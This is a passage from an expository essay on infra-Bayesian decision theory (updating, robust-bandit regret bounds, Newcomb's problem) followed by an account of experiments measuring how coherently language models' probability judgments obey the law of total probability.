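Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the reward the agent would get under its plan. The first part of the new pair keeps only the histories that fit, without scaling their weights back up. The second part adds to the constant the reward the agent expected from the histories it has now ruled out.

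After heads, each environment keeps a weight of 0.5. COPY gains a constant of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS a constant of 0.25.

| After heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. The worst cases match those of the two plans that say "tails" after tails, because the update only rearranges the original sum. An agent that can randomise will still want to say "tails" three-quarters of the time.

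The last step rescales the values, without changing their ranking, so that after heads, getting 0 for certain is worth 0 and getting 1 for certain is worth 1. Before rescaling, these are worth 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides the result by 0.5. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 and saying "heads" is worth 0.

The same rule helps the agent with the coin bet. After either answer, the values before rescaling are 0.5 for keeping the bet and 0.005 for selling it, so she keeps it. She also has no reason to pay to avoid the answer, because she can ignore it.

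If the set has only one member, the constant adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. After rescaling, the update is Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this in simulations with two slot-machine arms, where their infra-Bayesian agent with a single measure behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler studied a related family of updates in 1993. Each evaluates an act after an event by supposing that a fixed act determines the outcome in the cases that did not happen. Wang (2003) reports their result for Choquet expected utility, a close relative of the maxmin rule. For the agent's preferences to keep that form after updating, the fixed act must give either the best possible outcome or the worst. Supposing the best outcome leads to the Dempster–Shafer rule, which *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* contrasts with updating every prior separately.

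Neither supposition breaks the tie between saying "heads" and saying "tails" in the coin example, because the best outcome adds 0.5 to both environments and the worst adds 0. Infra-Bayesianism uses the agent's own planned rewards instead. As a result, the updated state is usually no longer a set of probability functions, so the theory needs scale factors and constants.

### What remains of the law of total probability

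Within each environment, the law holds exactly. For the agent as a whole, part of it survives. The value of a plan equals what the plan would guarantee if the observed branch paid nothing, plus a weight times the rescaled value after the observation. In the coin example, for heads,

0.5 = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5.

The weight of 0.5 is the gap between 0.75 and 0.25, which the agent used for rescaling. With a single environment, the weight would be the probability of heads, and the first term would be the probability of tails times the value given tails. The equation would then be the law of total probability with rewards in place of credences.

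The agent can no longer find a plan's value by averaging over both branches. For tails, the equation is 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 × 1, so the plan has a rescaled value of 1 after tails and 0.5 after heads. Each branch has a weight of 0.5, so the average is 0.75, but the plan is worth only 0.5. The average differs from the plan's value because the calculations use different worst cases. REVERSE HEADS would be the worse environment if the heads branch paid nothing, and COPY would be worse if the tails branch paid nothing.

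An infra-Bayesian agent therefore can't calculate a plan's value by averaging the values it expects to assign later. It can still compare plans correctly after each observation, which is all that dynamic consistency requires.

### How well such an agent can learn

Much of the recent work on learning with these hypotheses concerns robust bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. The true hypothesis, which the agent doesn't know, assigns each arm a set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the agent sees the outcome and collects the reward.

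Regret measures how much worse the agent does than a benchmark. Over T rounds, it is

T × V − (the agent's expected total reward),

where V is the highest reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Suppose one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second arm guarantees an average of 0.4, so the benchmark for 10,000 rounds is 4,000. An agent with a regret of 100 earns 3,900. This benchmark ignores the extra reward that the first arm might have paid. Comparing the agent with the best choice in hindsight would be more demanding, but in some problems with many steps per episode, the regret on that measure has to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

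Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a family of hypotheses defined by linear constraints and gives an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks as T grows. No algorithm can beat this rate on the whole family, because the family includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is already the best possible rate.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives regret bounds for general hypothesis classes. The bounds depend on how much reward an agent may have to give up when its actions don't tell it which hypothesis is true. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but together they largely settle which classes allow regret to grow more slowly than T^c for some c below 1. For tasks with several steps per episode, the paper also improves an earlier bound from T^(2/3) to √T. Over a million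 episodes, ignoring other factors, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

The infra-Bayesian method for learning which hypotheses fit resembles the markets of logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the market's predicted reward is too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The market's total error is therefore limited, because no bettor can keep profiting without eventually exceeding that total.

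*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the same idea to prediction. A learner may offer several labels at once, and its answer is correct if one of the labels is right and the true hypothesis permits all of them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds is either constant or proportional to √N or N, depending on the class of hypotheses. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies a related game in which the learner gives one label and several may be acceptable.

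### Environments that respond to the policy

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction of what you will do. An ordinary set of environments can't express this link, because each environment responds only to the agent's actions. Suppose the set contains one environment where the box is full and one where it is empty. The worst case is then $0 for taking only the opaque box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both.

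Diffractor and Vanessa fix this with what they call the Nirvana trick. Each environment contains a fixed prediction of the agent's policy, and if the agent ever does something else, it receives an enormous or infinite reward:

| Choice | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

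The worst case is now always an environment in which the predictor was correct, so the agent evaluates each policy as if the predictor had foreseen it, and therefore takes only the opaque box.

This looks like a device built to give the desired answer, and it works only for an agent that assumes the worst. Diffractor later wrote that the trick followed naturally once he had put the mathematics in its most elegant form. An infinite reward covers more decision problems than a finite one, but it requires policies that never randomise and fits learning theory less well. A finite reward can fail if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only for people who would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. If it wrongly expects you to take both, you find the large box empty and have no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

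Aryal and colleagues handle imperfect predictors by letting the probabilities depend directly on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy α, the expected reward is 10α for taking only the opaque box and 11 − 10α for taking both, so the agent should take only the opaque box if α is above 0.55, and their agent did. However, they had told it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and the problem involved no Knightian uncertainty. Any agent that maximised expected reward over policies with the same information would make the same choices.

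### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Giving hypotheses ordinary weights partly answers the worry that an agent that takes every conceivable disaster seriously may never do anything useful. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.05 to "anything may happen" and 0.95 to a hypothesis under which one arm guarantees 0.6 and another 0.5. The first hypothesis has a worst case of 0 whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which arm is better. The arms are worth 0.57 and 0.475, and the agent picks the first. But if the agent has Knightian uncertainty between the two hypotheses, both arms have a worst case of 0 and it has no reason to prefer either. How cautious the agent is therefore depends on which uncertainties its designer represents with probabilities.

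Aryal and colleagues measured the cost of caution in a game with two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky, and the Bayesian agents had a credence. The table gives the median regret, measured here against the best policy for the actual world:

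| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's credence in risk | Bayesian | Infra-Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly mistaken prior, but much worse than a Bayesian with an accurate prior when most worlds were safe. The reported figures imply that pulling the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, while avoiding the better arm loses only 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian who knew which arm gave the higher reward would therefore avoid it if her credence in a risky world were above 4 per cent. So these results are a good argument against extreme overconfidence but only a weak one against having a prior.

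A stronger defence of planning for the worst case is that it produces guarantees. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret earns at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If her supplier turns out to deliver every day, the builder can learn that stronger hypothesis and plan around it.

### Beliefs that depend on goals

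An infra-Bayesian agent's updates depend on its goals because its constants are amounts of reward, whereas a Bayesian can update her credences without considering what she wants. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same initial set and the same evidence can therefore end up in different states if they have different goals, or even different plans for a branch that neither reached.

If the agent in the coin example had foolishly resolved to say "heads" after the coin lands tails, the constants after it lands heads would be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" would then have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads".

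This is awkward if we want to ask the agent what it believes, or to use its beliefs for a purpose it didn't plan for. The agent could separate belief from goals again, but it would have to store its original set and all its observations, and redo the whole calculation for each new purpose.

### The cost of computation

Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents with too little computing power to model the world, so it would be a weakness if its own methods needed more than those agents have. Appel and Kosoy do not address efficiency. Aryal and colleagues' program runs only on small problems with a few possible outcomes.

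Kosoy and Pathak give the first efficient algorithm for a class of robust bandits. In their problem, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the true hypothesis is an unknown set of linear equations linking each arm to its possible average outcomes. The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that represents its current estimate of which combinations of arm and average outcome are possible. It plays the arm with the best worst case according to the ellipsoid. If the average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges it and chooses again.

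A simple version plays each arm for a fixed block of n rounds before checking. Averaging over n rounds leaves an error of about 1/√n, which adds about T/√n to the total regret, and the few blocks that enlarge the ellipsoid add about n each. Setting n to T^(2/3) balances these terms and gives regret of about T^(2/3). A better version checks after every round and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduces regret to about √T. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the AI model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

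Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious limit, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

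### The prior over hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism still needs a prior. The weights of 0.05 and 0.95 in the two-arm example were ordinary prior probabilities, and someone has to choose them. The objection that the evidence doesn't justify exact numbers applies to them too.

The choice of weights can matter fairly little for learning. With finitely many hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy give their bettors equal wealth, and the limit on the market's total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Going from a thousand hypotheses to a million adds about 7 to it.

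The choice of hypotheses matters more, because the regret bounds assume that at least one hypothesis in the agent's class is true. This weaker form of realizability is much easier to satisfy, since a true hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed. The designer can even include the hypothesis "anything may happen", which is certain to be true but guarantees almost nothing. For a stronger guarantee, the agent needs a hypothesis that is both true and useful. If the builder never considers that deliveries might depend on the date, the theory gives her no way to discover that they do.

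## How far language models obey the law of total probability

Infra-Bayesian agents exist so far only in theorems and small simulations, but people already ask language models how likely a company is to close or a share price is to fall. In recent tests, the best models came within about two percentage points of the law of total probability on average. Several others broke it in ways that persisted when the experimenter reworded the question. In this section, coherence means that a model's stated probabilities all fit a single classical probability function.

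### A predictor that should agree with itself

Some researchers want to build safe AI systems out of probability estimates. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely one claim is given another and is meant to have no goals of its own.

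The Predictor can answer a question by stating a number directly, which is fast but "potentially incoherent". Alternatively, a second component, the Explainer, can propose latent claims, which the data doesn't settle but which might explain it. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, for example, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor then estimates how likely each claim is and how likely the answer is given each claim, and the system averages the results.

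If the two methods disagree, the system's answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. This could be dangerous because the Predictor also acts as a guardrail. It estimates how likely an output is to cause harm, and the system withholds the output if the estimate is too high. To simplify, if the limit were a 3 per cent chance of harm, and the direct estimate were 2 per cent but the average over explanations were 5 per cent, the system would withhold the output only if it used the average.

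Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, J, that penalises such disagreement. J is zero if the Predictor's answers match the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that follow from the system's prior and its data) on every query, and positive otherwise. Because the posterior obeys the law of total probability, at least one of the numbers must be wrong if a direct answer differs from the average, so J is positive. J also penalises misleading explanations, because if a chain of claims doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of the claims and the conclusion can't all be consistent.

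A Predictor's probabilities could be perfectly consistent with each other and still be far from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real Predictor will never be exactly consistent, so the size of the remaining inconsistencies matters.

### How Potash measured the disagreement

Researchers first tested language models on rules simpler than the law of total probability. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked models about related events named in the prompt and found that the answers broke basic probability identities, much as people's do. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) notes that the violations were smaller in larger models. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues, who found conjunction errors, like those people make in the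 Linda problem, in 18.8 per cent of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5 per cent of people's.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) had models infer the latent claim from evidence in the prompt. This is a harder task, and closer to what Scientist AI's Predictor would have to do.

One item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The prompt says that claims of this kind are true 30 per cent of the time. It says that 65 per cent of news sources are careful, with 85 per cent of their reports correct, and that the rest are careless, with 55 per cent correct. It then gives the track records of three sources and their current reports. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will not close. The latent claim is that the Gazette is careful, and the correct probabilities are:

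- the Gazette is careful: 0.258
- the Gazette is careless: 0.742
- the plant closes, given that the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- the plant closes, given that the Gazette is careless: 0.374

Closure is less likely if the Gazette is careful, because its report is then better evidence. By the law of total probability, the chance that the plant closes is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model answers five questions about this item, one for each probability in the list and one for the chance that the plant closes. It answers each in a separate call, without seeing its other answers. Potash then compares the direct answer about the plant with the average computed from the other four.

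The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose a model's answers for all four probabilities in the list are correct, but its direct answer about the plant is 0.4. The log-odds of 0.4 is −0.405 and that of 0.307 is −0.814, so the residual is about 0.41. Near 50 per cent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Near 0 or 100 per cent it is much less, because a move from 1 to 2 per cent changes the log-odds by about as much as a move from 33 to 50 per cent.

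The test has four families of items:

- Source items, like the one about the plant, ask the model to judge how reliable a news source is.
- Diagnostic items give an inspection log for a pump, and the latent claim is which of three faults it has.
- HoVer items come from an existing collection of claims that take several steps to check. Each is a conjunction of sub-claims, and the latent claim is either the sub-claim that links the others or the reliability of a source. Invented names replace the real ones so that models can't answer from memory.
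- Causal items give a table of batteries by production line, charging speed and whether they kept their capacity, and ask what would happen if someone imposed a charging speed.

Each of the first three families has a full version, which states every probability, and a qualitative version, which uses words such as "usually". Potash knows the correct answer to every question, so he can measure accuracy separately from coherence. He also left out items whose probabilities were close to 0 or 1, because coherence would be too easy there.

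### Noise and persistent incoherence

Seven models from six companies each answered the same 1,590 prompts. All the figures below are in log-odds except those in the last column, which gives the average length of the reasoning that a model wrote before answering. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens |
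| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

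The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own averages by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The gap between these two models could easily be due to chance, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

A residual can arise because the model gives different numbers when the wording changes, or because its judgments conflict under every wording. To tell these causes apart, Potash put some of the items in three wordings. Residuals of 0.4, −0.4 and 0 for an item indicate noise, which averaging several answers would mostly remove, while residuals of 0.3 in all three wordings indicate a conflict that averaging would not remove. The persistent residual in the table estimates the typical size of the residuals caused by such conflicts, after subtracting the noise left in an average of three answers.

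GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and similar noise, but GLM's persistent residual is less than half of Gemini's and might be zero. Averaging repeated answers could therefore make GLM much more coherent, but Gemini would still have many of the same inconsistencies. Persistent incoherence also shows up clearly in Haiku and DeepSeek, and faintly in GPT-6.1 Sol. Unusually, DeepSeek is almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently violates the law on a few.

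The size and direction of the residual mostly vary from item to item, so a designer could not easily correct it by, say, subtracting 0.2 from every direct answer. Haiku's direct answers are slightly above its averages overall and Gemini's are slightly below, but these tendencies account for little of the residual.

When the source and diagnostic items stated every probability, no model's mean residual was above 0.055 on either family. The largest residuals came from the qualitative HoVer items, with means of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The difficulty of the HoVer items seems to come from combining several linked sub-claims. Vague words alone can't explain it, because the same two models had residuals of only 0.08 and 0.11 on the qualitative pump items.

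The models had little trouble with the causal items, but DeepSeek and GLM both gave an observed frequency when the question was about the effect of an action. DeepSeek's question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. The older line had made 54 per cent of the batteries. Among those charged slowly, 79.1 per cent from the older line and 38.6 per cent from the newer line had kept their capacity, so the correct answer is 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605. DeepSeek gave all of these component figures correctly but answered 0.6735, the share of all slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity (132 of 196). That share is too high because most of the slowly charged batteries came from the older line. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

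Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned least, although comparing different companies' models proves little. Potash therefore also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that drew more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero. Every model in the test did some reasoning, so these results don't show that a model could do as well with none.

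The samples are small. The comparison of models uses 95 items, and the estimates of noise and persistence use 83 cases from 57 items. The interval for Opus's persistent residual runs from 0 to 0.14, so its score of 0.00 doesn't show that it is more consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol. The models also ran at different effort settings, partly because of cost.

### What a large residual reveals

In every model, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the truth. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when the residual was 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The residual is still useful because anyone can compute it without knowing the correct answer.

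A user can't tell from the residual which estimate to trust. When Gemini's direct answer and its average were far apart, the average was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time, but Haiku's average was closer only 28 per cent of the time. Over all the questions, each model's average was closer than its direct answer less than half the time.

This is a mild warning for Scientist AI, since Bengio and colleagues expect averaging over explanations to improve the Predictor's answers. But none of these models had the training that Bengio and colleagues propose. Also, Potash chose the latent claims, whereas an Explainer would try to pick ones that make the question easier. A proof sketch may help a model judge a conjecture, even if considering whether the Vigoum Gazette is reliable doesn't help it judge the future of a textile plant.

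### Guaranteed profits from stock forecasts

The Dutch book theorem suggests another way to measure incoherence, by treating a model's probabilities as prices and calculating how much a bookmaker could make from them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) does this for selected relationships between forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) extends it to every relationship within a chosen set of events.

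A model received the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The next day's return, z, must fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or at least 1. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "z is between −1 and 1". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

The bookmaker's profit in each of the four ranges depends on his stakes, which must add up to no more than 1. He wants the largest profit he can guarantee in all four. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to limits, solves this exactly.

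In one of the worse cases, the probabilities were

- z is between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- z is between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- z is between −1 and 1: 0.8167.

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a third of a unit bet on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a unit bet on the wide one. He owes on the wide range anything he wins on the narrow ones, so he keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does. This profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, which is to raise each of the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lower the third by 0.011. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this equality always holds.

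The test covered 365,100 answers from 15 models, for 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's forecasts coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points in an average case. Newer models in the test, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did not score better than GPT-OSS-120B.

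The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. It was less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, which fits Potash's results for the HoVer items. Averaging five answers to each question made it only slightly more coherent, because it gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of the questions. Its incoherence was small, but most of it was therefore not random noise.

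Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a much larger effect, in some cases increasing incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent and a comment that the user felt optimistic. Even mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The gut feeling might increase incoherence by pulling every answer towards 0.7. If a model gives an event and its opposite 0.5 each, and the remark moves both answers to 0.6, they add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

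Coherence improved when the prompt gave the model the frequency of past returns in each range. It got worse when the model had to count the returns in each range itself, and worse again when the prompt included a news headline about the company. So a user can't assume that more detail will make forecasts more consistent.

### Do separate answers belong to one agent?

A defender of the models could argue that no agent holds all of these probabilities. Each session contains only one and has no memory of the others, so no single session is incoherent. In support of this, Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when they asked for all 14 probabilities in one prompt, so the model can apparently make its probabilities consistent when they appear together.

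This may be a good reason not to call the model irrational, but inconsistent answers can still harm people who rely on them. People combine forecasts from different sessions, and they can then lose money as the builder did when her prices were coherent only within each context. Scientist AI's Predictor has no memory between queries by design, and the designer of such a system needs its answers to be consistent across separate calls.

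Potash's items ask about the plant, not about what the model will do, and telling a model that the Gazette is careful can't affect whether the plant closes. So the objection to the disjunction-effect experiments, that telling people an outcome changes what they choose, doesn't apply here. If the five answers express credences based on the same records, they should obey the law.

It is less clear whether the models' responses express credences. Andrews and Sarkar say only that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense. In one of Jhang's experiments, models gave several estimates for each problem, either with or without a weight for each estimate. Asking for weights raised the average error on problems with a known Bayesian answer by 2.75 percentage points. Yet for a given set of estimates, using the weights instead of a plain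 average made almost no difference, so asking for weights had changed the estimates themselves. A credence shouldn't depend on whether weights are requested, so these outputs are at best a rough guide to whatever credences a model has.

### A claim of quantum structure

*Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2025) argues that ChatGPT and Gemini organise meaning in a quantum-like way, because their answers violate a form of Bell's inequalities.

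In one test, a model picks the best example of "The Animal Acts" from a list of four phrases. There are four lists, each combining a pair of animals (horse and bear, or tiger and cat) with a pair of sounds (growls and whinnies, or snorts and meows). Each choice counts as +1 or −1, depending on which animal goes with which sound. The score is the sum of the averages for three of the lists minus the average for the fourth. If a single classical distribution covered all the choices of animal and sound, the score could not exceed 2. Over 81 repetitions with a neutral prompt, ChatGPT scored 3.09.

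ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat 78 per cent of the time when the sounds on the list were growls and whinnies, but only 4 per cent of the time when they were snorts and meows. If one distribution covered all the choices, these rates would be equal. They differ because "the cat meows" is an excellent example of an animal acting and is available only on the second list. The four lists are four different questions, and classical probability doesn't require the answers to share one distribution.

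The results don't fit the usual quantum explanation either. When physicists measure two entangled particles separately, the choice of measurement on one doesn't change how often each result occurs on the other, and the score can't exceed about 2.83. ChatGPT's results violated both constraints, and Gemini, with the same neutral prompt, scored 4, the highest score mathematically possible. A program that used no probabilities would also score 4 if it always returned "the horse whinnies", "the horse snorts", "the tiger growls" and "the cat meows" for the four lists.

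Aerts and colleagues can describe such data with a more general quantum model, in which the measurements themselves are entangled. But Bell's test is informative in physics because the two choices are kept separate, and this model does not keep them separate.

They also report that word frequencies in stories written by the models follow Bose–Einstein statistics, which describe particles such as photons. Under their formula, a common word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, a pattern long known in ordinary texts. This result concerns how often words occur, so it can't show whether a model's probabilities obey the law of total probability.

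### Testing choices and training for coherence

The experiments by Potash and by Andrews and Sarkar elicited probabilities, so they don't test the sure-thing principle, which is about choices. Language models would be convenient subjects for such a test because an experimenter could give the same model all three versions of a gamble like Tversky and Shafir's in separate sessions, so that no answer could influence another. If the model's choices varied from session to session, the experimenter would again have only rates and could apply only the disjunction law. She would also have to invent new gambles, because the famous ones may be in the model's training data.

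To improve coherence, Andrews and Sarkar suggest training a model on groups of related questions, using the bookmaker's guaranteed profit as a penalty. This would not require knowing what actually happened. They have not tried it, but the near-perfect answers to 14 questions in one prompt suggest that a model could learn to consider related events before answering any one of them.

The risk is that a model would learn to be coherent without being accurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. So is one who gives each of the four ranges a probability of 1/4, whatever the stock has done before. On any of Potash's items where the latent claim has two possibilities, a model could get a residual of zero by answering 0.5 to every question. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model in his test, had an average error about four times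 its average residual. (Some of this comes from the qualitative items, where two sensible readers could give "usually" different numbers and both be coherent.)

Becoming coherent guarantees some improvement in accuracy, as the accuracy argument predicts. If the model with the three stock forecasts moved each by 0.011 to make them fit, it would lower their total Brier score by only 3 × 0.011², or about 0.0004, whatever the return turned out to be. Across the 15 models, however, coherence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, a much closer link than such a small gain would suggest. A more likely explanation is that some models make better use of the past returns, which improves both.

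A developer training for coherence would therefore also need to reward accuracy. Scientist AI's objective would do this in principle, because only the posterior gets a penalty of zero. For other models, a developer could add the bookmaker's profit to an ordinary accuracy score on questions with known answers. The forecaster who always says 1/4 would then score worse than one who had studied the returns.
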